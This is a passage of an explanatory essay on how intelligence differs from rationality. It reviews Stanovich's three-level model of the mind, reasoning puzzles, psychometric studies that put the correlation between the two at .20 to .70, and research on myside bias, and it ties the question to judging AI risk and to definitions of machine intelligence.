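# Intelligence without rationality, and what it means for judging AI risk

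## What is the difference between intelligence and rationality?

Psychologists who study reasoning distinguish intelligence from rationality, though everyday words like "smart" and "clever" tend to blur the two. Roughly, intelligence is how well a person can think when they try, and rationality is how well their beliefs fit the evidence and their actions serve their goals. Intelligent people are on the whole somewhat more rational, but a brilliant person can still believe nonsense or manage their own life badly. How closely the two are linked matters for the debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, because much of the hope in that debate depends on very able researchers, and more capable AI systems, judging the danger correctly.

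Modern intelligence testing dates from 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet put together thirty short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. Today's standard tests still mix many kinds of tasks, including vocabulary, arithmetic, short-term memory and spatial puzzles. People who do well on one kind tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists call the general ability behind this pattern *g*. Many psychologists also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. In *Universal Intelligence*, a survey of definitions of intelligence, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) count these tests among the most reliable in psychology and note that the scores predict academic performance well, but the dispute over rationality is about what the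 tests leave out.

Rationality can be epistemic, which means holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence, or instrumental, which means choosing the actions that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, list typical failures of each kind. Epistemic failures include overconfidence and weighing evidence in favour of one's own side, while instrumental failures include letting short-term rewards crowd out long-term well-being. The two kinds are connected because an action based on a false belief will seldom get a person what they want.

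People with high intelligence-test scores can still hold badly supported beliefs, which is a failure of epistemic rationality. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, an essay on Stanovich's work, describes a survey of one Canadian club of Mensa, a society that admits people on the basis of high intelligence-test scores. In that survey, 44% of members believed in astrology and 51% in biorhythms (the idea that fixed cycles starting at birth determine a person's good and bad days). One club is a narrow sample, and without a comparison group we can't use these figures to judge whether intelligent people are more likely than others to hold such beliefs.

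An accountant who wants to retire at sixty might be able to work out compound interest without a calculator, yet put off paying into a pension until she is fifty. This is a failure of instrumental rationality, because her beliefs are accurate and she knows exactly what the delay costs her, but she doesn't act to reach her goal.

Neurologists have seen much starker cases in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. This damage can severely impair how patients manage daily life while leaving their measured intelligence intact. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell described such patients as perfectly rational people who lack judgement. Keith Stanovich, the University of Toronto psychologist whose work dominates this subject, disagreed, telling Visser in *Interview with Keith Stanovich* that nobody who lacks judgement can be rational. He is right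 under the definitions above. He also argues that rational people can be emotional, because feelings often steer people to roughly the right response and the test of rationality is whether people achieve their goals.

### Stanovich's three minds

Stanovich uses a model that divides the mind into three levels of control to explain why ability and rationality can diverge. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) describes the model.

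The lowest level is what he calls the autonomous mind, a large and mixed collection of processes that run by themselves, such as recognising a face, reading a familiar word, or using any skill that practice has made automatic. These processes don't use working memory, the limited store of things a person can keep in mind while working on them. They are usually fast and supply a default response to whatever comes up. People differ fairly little at this level.

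The algorithmic mind, the next level up, is the mind's computing power. It can hold back the default response, and it can keep an imagined situation going ("suppose the ball costs five cents") without confusing it with the real one. Both abilities rely heavily on working memory. People differ a lot in them, and tests of fluid intelligence measure the differences.

The reflective mind is the top level. It consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, which are the ways they tend to think when nobody has told them how. For example, people differ in whether they collect information before making up their minds and whether they match the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence.

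The levels work in sequence. A person starts with a default response. If something at the reflective level prompts them to reconsider it, the algorithmic level suppresses the default and works through alternatives, which may produce a better answer. Computing power therefore matters only once a person starts to reconsider, and someone can have a great deal of it but seldom use it on important questions.

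This is also why an intelligence test can miss the difference. Psychologists distinguish best performance from typical performance. In a test, the examiner tells people to do their best, and they know that each item contains a problem. Outside the test, people have to notice for themselves that there is a problem and decide how much effort it deserves. A puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which Stanovich discusses in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, illustrates this. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne. Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? More than 80% of people answer that one cannot tell, because the puzzle doesn't say whether Anne is married. But the answer is yes either way. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most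 people have the computing power to reason through both cases, and they can do so once something signals that they need to, for instance when "cannot be determined" is missing from the options.

Besides computing power and a willingness to use it, a person needs *mindware*, the psychologist David Perkins's term for the learned rules, strategies and knowledge that a problem calls for, such as the rules of probability. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a virus, and a test detects every carrier but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, the test will flag the one carrier and about 50 of the 999 others, so someone picked at random who tests positive has a one in 51 chance, or about 2%, of carrying the virus. The most common answer is 95%. Someone who has never learned to start from the base rate (how common the virus is) will probably not work this out on the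 spot, however quick they are. Stanovich calls the missing rule a mindware gap. He also writes of contaminated mindware, which is acquired beliefs, such as astrology, that resist criticism and do their holder no good.

In this model, rational thinking needs computing power, the disposition to use it, and the right mindware. Stanovich told Visser that intelligence tests assess only the computing power.

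The model belongs to a family called dual-process theories, which divide thinking into automatic and effortful processes. Some of the best evidence for these theories comes from arguments in which logic conflicts with belief. In experiments from 1983, 71% of participants accepted an invalid argument whose conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but only 10% accepted an argument of exactly the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. Critics such as Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer reply that a single kind of process with two conflicting rules would produce the same pattern. Evans and Stanovich concede that conflict alone doesn't show that there are two kinds, but they point to what happens when experimenters impose a time limit or make people memorise something during the task. People then reason less accurately and rely more on belief,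 whereas a task that had merely become harder should produce more random error. This is decent evidence for two kinds of processing. The claim that matters most for comparing ability with rationality is more modest: how well people can think and how they tend to think are different things to measure. That could be true even if the critics are right that there is only one kind of process.

Evans and Stanovich stress that automatic thinking often gives the right answer, especially when long practice has linked it to useful cues, and that effortful thinking can also produce biases.

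### Three ways to get the bat and ball wrong

In the best-known problem in this field, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People have to work out the price of the ball.

Many people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the pair costs 2x + 1.00. The pair costs $1.10, so x = 0.05, and the ball costs five cents.

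*Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) lists three ways to go wrong: failures of detection, mindware and inhibition. In a detection failure, the solver never notices that ten cents needs checking, so they don't use the arithmetic they learned at school. In a mindware failure, they lack the necessary rule. They may take "$1.00 more than the ball" to mean "$1.00", or not know how to turn the sentence into a sum, so a second look won't help because they have nothing to check the answer against. In an inhibition failure, they sense that something is off and know how such problems work, but still return to ten cents because they don't hold off the tempting answer long enough to replace it.

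Intelligence should help people most with carrying out the correction. It should also help them know the rule, since intelligent people tend to get more schooling. It helps less with noticing that a correction is needed, and large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard have wrongly answered ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem.

In real people the three failures are hard to distinguish. Meyer and Frederick (2023) ran 59 studies with 72,310 participants, most of them on this one problem. In some studies they told people that ten cents was wrong. They call those who then switched to five cents careless, because these people had evidently been able to solve the problem all along. They call those who stuck with ten cents even after the correction hopeless, and the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants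 did this. One version, reproduced in the blog post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, stated the correct answer below the problem and told people to type it in, but 23% failed to. Some of them presumably weren't reading, as happens in online surveys, but a lack of reflection alone can't easily explain all of this stubbornness.

Byrd reports that reflection tests involving mathematics correlated with people's moral decisions in the same way as a plain mathematics test, but reflection tests built on logic did not. The bat-and-ball problem therefore seems to measure a mix of the habit of checking and skill with numbers, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone which one was missing.

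Stanovich has suggested that the failures might be linked by how well a person has learned the relevant rule. The better they know it, the more easily they notice that their first answer breaks it, until the rule becomes automatic and the right answer comes to mind first. Burič tested this on 196 adults. On average, they solved 3.54 out of four logic problems when the tempting answer was correct and 0.86 out of four when it was wrong. To measure how automatic a person's rules were, Burič had them answer other problems within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. People with more automatic rules reasoned a little more accurately, but on most measures they were no better at noticing the conflict. The list of failures is useful, but the theory of how they connect has little support so far.

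### Dysrationalia, and an argument about words

Stanovich coined "dysrationalia", modelled on "dyslexia", to mean poor rational thinking in people of adequate intelligence. He wrote *Dysrationalia* (Stanovich, 1993) for specialists in learning disabilities, who commonly defined a disability by a gap between a child's IQ and the child's achievement in, for example, reading. He objected that such definitions depend on what the IQ test covers. If the tests covered more skills, or fewer, these disabilities would become more or less common without any change in the children. As a "demonstration proof", he constructed a new disability in the same way, using rational thinking, a skill the tests leave out. He coined the term to make this argument about diagnosis, not to name an established disorder. In his later writing, he uses it more broadly to draw attention to everything that intelligence tests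 miss.

One objection is that this distinction depends on defining intelligence narrowly, and many psychologists have defined it broadly. Binet thought its core was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". David Wechsler, who designed the most widely used tests, included the ability to think rationally. Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life, which is very nearly instrumental rationality. His definition rules out an intelligent person who is bad at pursuing their own goals.

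Stanovich replies that the tests don't match the broad definitions. Many accounts of intelligence mention good decision-making, but Stanovich and West find nothing like a measure of it on the standard tests. Stanovich also thinks that broadening the meaning of the word backfires. He argues in Scientific American that after a century of testing, people hear "IQ" when they hear "intelligence", so a broader meaning only raises the prestige of the scores. Ordinary speakers already distinguish intelligence from rationality. If intelligence meant acting in the best way possible, "smart but acting stupid" would be a contradiction. The review *What Intelligence Tests Miss* repeats this point from Stanovich's 2009 book.

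The objection is right that the gap appears only under the narrow meaning of "intelligence". But relabelling the test scores wouldn't change any of the observations, such as whether people with high scores neglect base rates. Stanovich also doesn't treat intelligence and rationality as completely separate. In his account, rational thinking depends partly on computing power, so the two should be somewhat correlated, and his figures show a modest correlation.

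With machines the choice of definition has larger consequences. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any system at all, and IQ would not do. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people, and some of the tasks behind it, such as remembering digits, are trivial for a computer. From the psychologists' definitions they distilled their own, on which intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that perceives and acts. The formal version is

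Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An agent scores highly by collecting a lot of reward in many environments, and simple environments count for more. Nobody can run this as a test. It is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges in attempting a practical substitute.

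Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is close to instrumental rationality but not identical to it. Stanovich defines instrumental rationality relative to a person's own goals and resources, so someone of modest ability can be fully rational. Legg and Hutter don't adjust for an agent's limited resources, and the agent's goal comes from outside, as reward. Accurate beliefs raise an agent's score only where they help it collect more reward. Still, a machine that is more intelligent in their sense is, by definition, better at getting what it aims for.

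That makes it easy to switch from one meaning to another without noticing. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that using "more intelligent" for one concept when comparing two AI systems and another when comparing two people will cause needless misunderstandings. Chen proposes a single definition for both, the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. These two abilities look a lot like epistemic and instrumental rationality, so a definition designed to cover both people and machines includes much of what Stanovich wants to exclude.

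From here on, *intelligence* or *cognitive ability* in people means what intelligence tests measure, which is how well someone reasons, remembers and solves new problems when doing their best. For AI systems, *capability* means how well a system performs on the tasks people set it. Legg and Hutter's broader sense of intelligence applies only where the text names it. Neither term includes good judgement by definition, so whether more intelligent people or more capable systems also hold better-founded beliefs is an empirical question.

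## How strongly does intelligence predict rational thinking?

To measure how strongly intelligence predicts rational thinking, psychologists need a rationality score to compare with an intelligence-test score. They usually get one from problems that have a correct answer according to logic or probability theory, but also a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. People score points by avoiding the wrong answer.

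### Problems with a trap

The most famous of these problems is about a woman called Linda. People read a short description that makes her sound like a feminist activist, then choose which of two statements is more probable: that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, because in logic a statement that joins two claims is a conjunction.

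Tests of base-rate neglect, the mistake behind the 95% answer to the virus problem, often use stereotypes instead of medical statistics. For example, test-takers read a typically male description of someone picked at random from a group of 996 women and 4 men, then judge whether that person is a man or a woman. Women outnumber men by 249 to one, so "woman" is the better answer unless the description is at least 249 times as likely to be true of a man as of a woman. Many people answer "man" because of the stereotype.

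The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other, and people have to pick the two cards that would show whether it is true. Most people correctly pick the A. Many also pick the 4, but that card can't disprove the rule, because other letters can have even numbers too. The correct second choice is the 7, because an A on its back would prove the rule false.

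### A correlation of .54

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave these three kinds of problem, and a fourth, to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the rest of Atlanta. About half had some college education. All of them also took ten tests of cognitive ability. Three tests measured fluid intelligence, for instance by having people complete a pattern of shapes, and three measured working memory. The other four measured attention control, the ability to stick to a goal when an automatic response gets in the way. In one of these, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen, and people have to look at the opposite side, where a letter appears for a tenth of a second.

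A score on any one test is partly noise, so the researchers estimated one latent factor from the rationality tests and another from the ability tests. A latent factor is what a set of tests has in common, and in theory it is free of the random error in the separate scores. The two factors correlated at .54, which means they share 29% of their variance (.54 squared). That is a strong link by the standards of psychology, but most of the variation in rationality is still unrelated to variation in intelligence.

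Burgoyne and colleagues then tested whether the two factors were one. A model that fixed the correlation between them at 1 fitted the data much worse. In another model, general intelligence could explain scores on every task, and a second factor could explain only what remained in the rationality tests. If those tests were ordinary intelligence tests with unusual questions, they should have had nothing left in common, but they still had nearly as much in common as before. The Linda-type problems, for example, had a loading of .73 on the second factor and .45 on general intelligence, where 1 would be a perfect link.

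The study also suggests how intelligence helps people think rationally. Rationality correlated at .56 with fluid intelligence, .49 with attention control and .44 with working memory. Once the researchers adjusted for attention control, working memory no longer significantly predicted rationality, and the correlation with fluid intelligence fell to .32. This fits Stanovich's account of the algorithmic mind, which has to hold back a default response before it can work out a better one. The result is tentative, because attention control and fluid intelligence at first correlated at .93, too closely to tell apart, and the researchers had to drop one of the attention tests to separate them.

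The study's rationality tests were much weaker measures than its intelligence tests. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is how consistently a test ranks people. The intelligence tests had reliabilities between .72 and .91, while the four rationality tests had .44, .46, .66 and .69. People solved on average fewer than one in ten of the Wason problems, so the task barely distinguished between them. On the Linda-type problems, they averaged 2.3 correct out of seven, worse than if they had tossed a coin.

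On the fourth task, people who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers. The task used medical problems like the one about the virus. In one, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is right 99.5% of the time, so a person who tests positive has a 67% chance of having the disease. Burgoyne and colleagues scored people by how far their answers were from the correct figure. They suspect the wording caused the reversed result, because some items left out the false-alarm rate or gave it in a confusing way. The scoring may also have contributed. Someone who ignores the base rate and answers 99.5% is more than 30 points off, while someone who guesses 50% is only 17 points off without having reasoned any better.

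The researchers left this task out of their rationality factor because it would have made the factor hard to interpret. That is understandable, but excluding a test with the opposite result makes rationality look more unified than it may be. Stanovich and West found the same reversal in 1998, so it probably isn't a fluke of one sample.

The rationality factor that remained mostly reflected probabilistic reasoning. It accounted for 74% of the variance in the Linda-type problems, 33% in the stereotype problems and only 11% in the Wason task. So the .54 mainly describes how intelligence relates to the single skill of not letting a vivid character sketch override the odds. Burgoyne and colleagues add that the questions' similar format may have raised the correlations among the rationality tests.

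Some of the official answers are also debatable. One problem describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse. He comes from a sample in which farmhouse residents outnumber condo residents by about 332 to one. Someone who thinks the description is 300 times as likely to fit a condo resident as a farmhouse resident should consider the two answers almost equally likely, yet the scoring treats "condo" as an error.

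### From .20 to .70

Other studies have found correlations both lower and higher than .54. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on single tasks of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at roughly .20 to .35. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff combined several decision-making tasks into one score. Burgoyne and colleagues note that this score correlated at .61 with Raven's Matrices, a test of completing patterns.

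The broadest measure so far is the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART, which Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak presented in their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*. Stanovich described it to Visser in *Interview with Keith Stanovich (2016)*. Its 20 subtests cover both epistemic and instrumental rationality. Some measure useful knowledge, including financial literacy, and four are questionnaires about contaminated mindware, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. Four further questionnaires measure thinking dispositions but don't count towards the total score. The total score is fairly reliable, at .86, although four subtests fall below .60. The CART is still a prototype and has no norms for judging whether a score is high or low.

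In *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, the psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017) pointed out that CART totals closely track ability. In the book's own data, they correlated at .695 with a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist.

| Measure of rationality | Measure of ability | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning tasks (Stanovich and West) | Various | .20 to .35 | 4% to 12% |
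| Several tasks combined (Stanovich and West, 1998) | SAT | .53 | 28% |
| Latent factor from three tasks (Burgoyne and colleagues) | Latent factor from ten tests | .54 | 29% |
| Decision-making battery (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff) | Raven's Matrices | .61 | 37% |
| CART total (Ritchie) | Short verbal test | .695 | 48% |

The SAT, an American college admissions test, works well as a stand-in for an intelligence test. *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (2004) reports a correlation of .82 between SAT scores and general intelligence in a sample of 917 people.

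Much of the spread in these figures comes from noise. An unreliable test can't correlate highly with anything, because part of each score is chance. The highest expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, the stereotype problems had a reliability of .46 and Raven's Matrices had a reliability of .81, so even if the underlying skills were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the tests would be √(.46 × .81) = .61. The observed correlation was .33, and dividing it by .61 gives an estimated correlation of .54 between the skills themselves. The same calculation gives .52 for the Linda-type problems, but only .26 for the Wason task.

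Single-task correlations therefore make intelligence look like a weaker predictor of rational thinking than it is. Many of them also come from university students, who vary less in ability than the population does, which lowers the figures further. Stanovich and West rightly say that their range leaves room for large discrepancies even after corrections for both problems, but so would a correlation of .54, and anyone who sees only the uncorrected figures will underestimate the link. Combining many tasks, as the CART does, averages out much of the noise and covers more kinds of thinking.

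The design of an experiment also affects the answer. Suppose doctors tell some patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate and others that it has a 10% death rate. Only people who see both descriptions get a strong hint that the two should lead to the same choice, and able people can act on it. Stanovich and West report that when each participant sees only one version, intelligence has very little to do with many of the classic errors, including framing effects (as in the operation example), base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, anchoring (being pulled towards an irrelevant number) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). People seldom see the same choice described in two ways outside the laboratory, so these results may be a better guide to everyday judgement than the higher correlations in the table.

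### Is rationality a separate trait?

Ritchie thinks that the correlation of .695 between the CART and a short ability test badly damages the idea that intelligence tests miss rationality. A correlation of that size means that the two tests share 48% of their variance. Ritchie puts it at nearly 50%, but in the same sentence he mistakenly says over two thirds. He expects the true overlap to be larger than the measured one, because the ability test was so short and both scores contained measurement error, and he is very likely right. Correcting for the unreliability of the CART alone raises the correlation to about .75, or 56% of the variance.

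Ritchie also accuses Stanovich, West and Toplak, who created the test, of risking the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two tests measure different things because they have different names. The usual defence is to show that the new test has incremental validity, meaning that it predicts something important that the old one doesn't. Stanovich and his colleagues say in their preface that this isn't their concern, which Ritchie finds baffling.

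*Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes a more recent challenge from Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh. Bates analysed the scores of 1,570 Australian twins on tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding, and on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of trick questions that includes the bat-and-ball problem. A single general factor explained performance on all the tests, and adding a separate factor for rationality didn't improve the explanation. Scores on the reflection test were also highly heritable, and much of the genetic influence on them was the same as for intelligence. Bates considers the reflection test a very good short IQ test.

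That finding is strong evidence about the cognitive reflection test, but weaker evidence about rationality. The test has only a few questions, and the bat-and-ball problem depends partly on skill with numbers. A study with only one rationality test also can't show whether different rationality tests share something beyond intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues found that three such tests did.

Stanovich replies that the critics are asking the wrong question. He told Visser that the aim was to measure rational thinking in its own right, not to improve on IQ tests as a predictor. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter that presents the CART, adds that the two concepts have different places in a model of the mind, so even a high correlation wouldn't make them the same thing. This is a fair point, since a reading test is worth having even though bright children tend to read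 better. But we can't infer from a conceptual difference how often people with high ability are irrational. To estimate that, we need to know how strongly the two are correlated.

The best answer to Ritchie's challenge comes from Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff. In their study, as Burgoyne and colleagues describe it, people with lower decision-making scores reported more bad life outcomes on a questionnaire, even when the researchers compared people of equal fluid intelligence. So rationality tests can predict something that an intelligence test doesn't. But fluid intelligence is only one part of ability, and a single test measures it imperfectly, so some of what looks like a separate effect of rationality may be intelligence that the test missed.

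Even if rationality is more than intelligence, it may be several skills rather than one. A single dimension accounts for only 30.7% of the variance across the CART's subtests. Stanovich expected this, and compares rationality to driving. Braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road are all part of driving skill because they help prevent accidents, whether or not people who brake well also corner well.

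*Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) describes a separate problem within the subtests. The researchers gave a Dutch translation of a shorter, twelve-part version to 185 first-year engineering students and checked whether the questions within each part measured a single thing. In two parts all the questions did, in three parts some did, and in the other seven none did. The students found the questions repetitive and left a fifth of the answers blank on average, and the researchers counted the remaining blanks in the reasoning parts as wrong, which may partly explain the result. Even so, a person's score on one part is probably too rough to support firm conclusions about that person.

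### What dispositions add

Stanovich's model predicts that thinking dispositions explain some of the variation in rationality that intelligence does not. Studies using questionnaires have found this effect, but it is small. According to Burgoyne and colleagues, Richard West and colleagues found in 2008 that a combination of several disposition scales explained a further 3% of the variance in rationality after accounting for SAT scores.

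The scale that has attracted most interest measures actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view, weigh it fairly and delay conclusions. The psychologist Jonathan Baron introduced the idea in the 1980s. The first widely used questionnaire asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues" (Stanovich and Toplak, *Trust and Contested Beliefs*). In a 1997 study, Stanovich and West found that students with higher AOT scores were better at judging the quality of arguments, even after allowing for cognitive ability.

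Stanovich and Toplak have since tested whether AOT helps people tell real conspiracies from imaginary ones. They used old conspiracy theories because investigators have had plenty of time to confirm or refute them. AOT correlated at .36 with the ability to tell true theories from false ones, more strongly than any other attitude or trait they measured. General distrust didn't help much, because distrustful people believed more of both the true and the false theories. People who readily accepted what governments say rejected both kinds. Those with high AOT scores rejected the false theories without rejecting the true ones.

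There are reasons to be cautious about this. AOT scores are based on what people say about good thinking, and some people may endorse open-mindedness without practising it. In the United States, liberals score higher than conservatives, with a correlation of .36 in this sample. Stanovich and Toplak argue that AOT doesn't just measure liberalism, since high scorers were less inclined to both left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism. AOT also doesn't predict myside bias, which is surprising because the scale is about considering opposing views fairly.

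Cognitive reflection predicts rational thinking much more strongly, but it is less clearly a disposition. In 2011, Toplak, West and Stanovich gave people 15 rational-thinking tasks. According to *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, the combined score on these tasks correlated more strongly with the reflection test than with measures of intelligence or of executive functioning (the control of attention and impulses). The researchers' explanation was that a reflection test shows whether people settle for an easy answer, whereas a questionnaire only records what they say about their habits.

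Ability may explain more of that success than they allowed. Welsh (2022), in *What is the CRT?*, points out that many studies of decision-making used crude measures of intelligence, such as self-reported college entrance scores. A crude measure predicts less, which makes the reflection test look better by comparison. Welsh gave 301 people a seven-question version of the test, including four questions that needed no calculation, along with a large set of tests of ability, personality and thinking style. Reflection scores correlated at .63 with fluid intelligence and .47 with quantitative ability, but only .27 with AOT, and were not significantly related to conscientiousness. Using a reflection test to predict bias is also somewhat circular, because its questions are themselves problems with a trap, so its success partly shows that people who avoid some traps avoid others.

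Need for cognition, a different kind of disposition, is how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of many studies of this trait and a closely related one. Across 8,479 people, the correlation with general intelligence was .23. It was .18 for fluid intelligence and .26 for crystallised intelligence.

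A correlation of .23 means that enjoyment of thinking and ability at it share only about 5% of their variance, so many people have one without much of the other. This supports the distinction between how well people can think and how they tend to think, but it doesn't show that people who enjoy thinking are more rational. They also weren't significantly better at suppressing automatic responses (the correlation was .04).

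Dispositions may matter more than the questionnaires suggest, and a promising alternative is to measure what people do. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Simon Jackson, Sabina Kleitman and others estimated how quickly people grow confident as evidence comes in, and how much evidence they need before they commit to a decision. People who were slower to become confident and demanded more evidence reasoned better. Together with fluid intelligence, these two habits accounted for everything the reasoning tests had in common. If other researchers confirm this, part of what intelligence tests miss may be the ability to tell when one has enough evidence to decide.

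### What a correlation of .54 means for one person

Suppose someone has an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average and in the top 2 or 3% of the population. How likely is this person to be less rational than the average person?

If ability and rationality each follow a bell curve and their correlation is .54, about one in ten people with an IQ of 130 would be less rational than average. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. With a correlation of r, people at that level have an average rationality 2r standard deviations above the population average, and they vary around their own average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For r = .54, these values are 1.08 and 0.84. The population average is therefore 1.08 ÷ 0.84 = 1.28 of the group's standard deviations below the group's average, and 10% of a bell curve lies below that point. The share who are less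 rational than average would be 26% with r = .30, which is close to the figures for single tasks, and 2.5% with r = .70, which is close to the figure for the CART.

Ability therefore improves the odds a great deal, since someone picked at random has a 50% chance of being more rational than average. But the average person gets most of these problems wrong, so a person can be more rational than average without getting most of them right. With r = .54, the typical person with an IQ of 130 is more rational than about 86% of the population, but could still fail many of the problems.

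The calculation changes for a group of people who are all very able, such as the researchers at a leading laboratory. Suppose that a group's abilities are only half as spread out as the population's, and that the link between ability and rationality otherwise works in the same way. A difference in ability then has less room to show its effect, while everything else that makes people more or less rational varies as much as before. The correlation within the group becomes

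(.54 × .5) ÷ √(.54² × .5² + 1 − .54²) = .27 ÷ .88 ≈ .31

Ability now shares about 9% of its variance with rationality instead of 29%. If the group's members average two standard deviations above the population in ability, they still average 1.08 standard deviations above it in rationality, as long as only ability affected who got in. But differences in ability within the group are a weak guide to whose judgement to trust. When two people are picked at random, the abler one is also the more rational one about 68% of the time in the whole population and about 60% of the time in this group.

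## Does intelligence stop people favouring their own side?

Myside bias means producing, testing or judging evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Writers often confuse two claims about it. The first is that intelligence doesn't reduce myside bias, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The second, more alarming claim is that intelligence increases it, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. This claim rests largely on one famous experiment, and most independent attempts to repeat its key result have failed.

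Bias and accuracy are separate measures. Suppose people with weak number skills read a table of figures correctly 50% of the time when the right answer suits their politics and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Their bias is the ten-point gap. If people with strong skills score 70% and 60%, they are more accurate but equally biased. If they score 75% and 55%, the gap has doubled, so ability has made the bias worse, even though they still do better than the weaker group on both kinds of question. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the claim that ability makes bias worse depends on finding one.

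### As biased as everyone else

In the 1980s, David Perkins asked people to list arguments about an issue. More intelligent people thought of more arguments, but intelligence was much less related to how many they listed against their own position. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, describes this result and the studies that followed. In some of those studies, Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise badly designed imaginary experiments. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms whether or not they liked the conclusions, but they criticised experiments more harshly when they disliked the conclusions, just as much as everyone else did.

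In 2007, Stanovich and West studied the biases people bring from ordinary life. Smokers, for example, were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. They made eight comparisons in two experiments with 1,484 university students and found very little evidence that such gaps were smaller among the more able students. The 2013 review reports 15 questions that showed such a gap, and the gap was not smaller in the more able group on any of them.

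A gap between smokers and non-smokers may partly reflect differences in what the two groups have read, rather than bias. Assigning people to groups at random avoids this problem. In one experiment in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008), some American participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban that. Some of the gap might come from reluctance to tell another country what to do, but it was as large among participants above the median in intelligence as among those below.

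This is puzzling, because more intelligent people are better at a similar task, judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know. Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the difference to the instructions. In the logic experiments, researchers tell people to assume that the premises are true and to judge only whether the conclusion follows. In the studies of myside bias, people rate arguments or write their own, and nobody tells them to set their opinions aside. This fits Stanovich's model of the mind, in which computing power helps only after something has prompted a person to reconsider. People hardly ever get such an instruction outside a courtroom.

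Most of these participants were university students, whose narrow range of ability makes any link harder to detect. The review acknowledges this but notes that several of the correlations were zero, not just low. This is a reasonable reply, because other biases do correlate with ability in student samples.

### The paradox of open-minded thinking

Scores on questionnaires measuring actively open-minded thinking (AOT) don't predict who avoids myside bias either, even though Jonathan Baron and his colleagues have described AOT as a set of dispositions "aimed at avoiding 'myside bias'". Stanovich and Toplak (2023) admit this with some embarrassment in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, after 25 years of work on the scale. The questionnaires do predict who avoids many other errors, including the conjunction fallacy, framing effects and the gambler's fallacy (the belief that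 a run of heads makes tails more likely).

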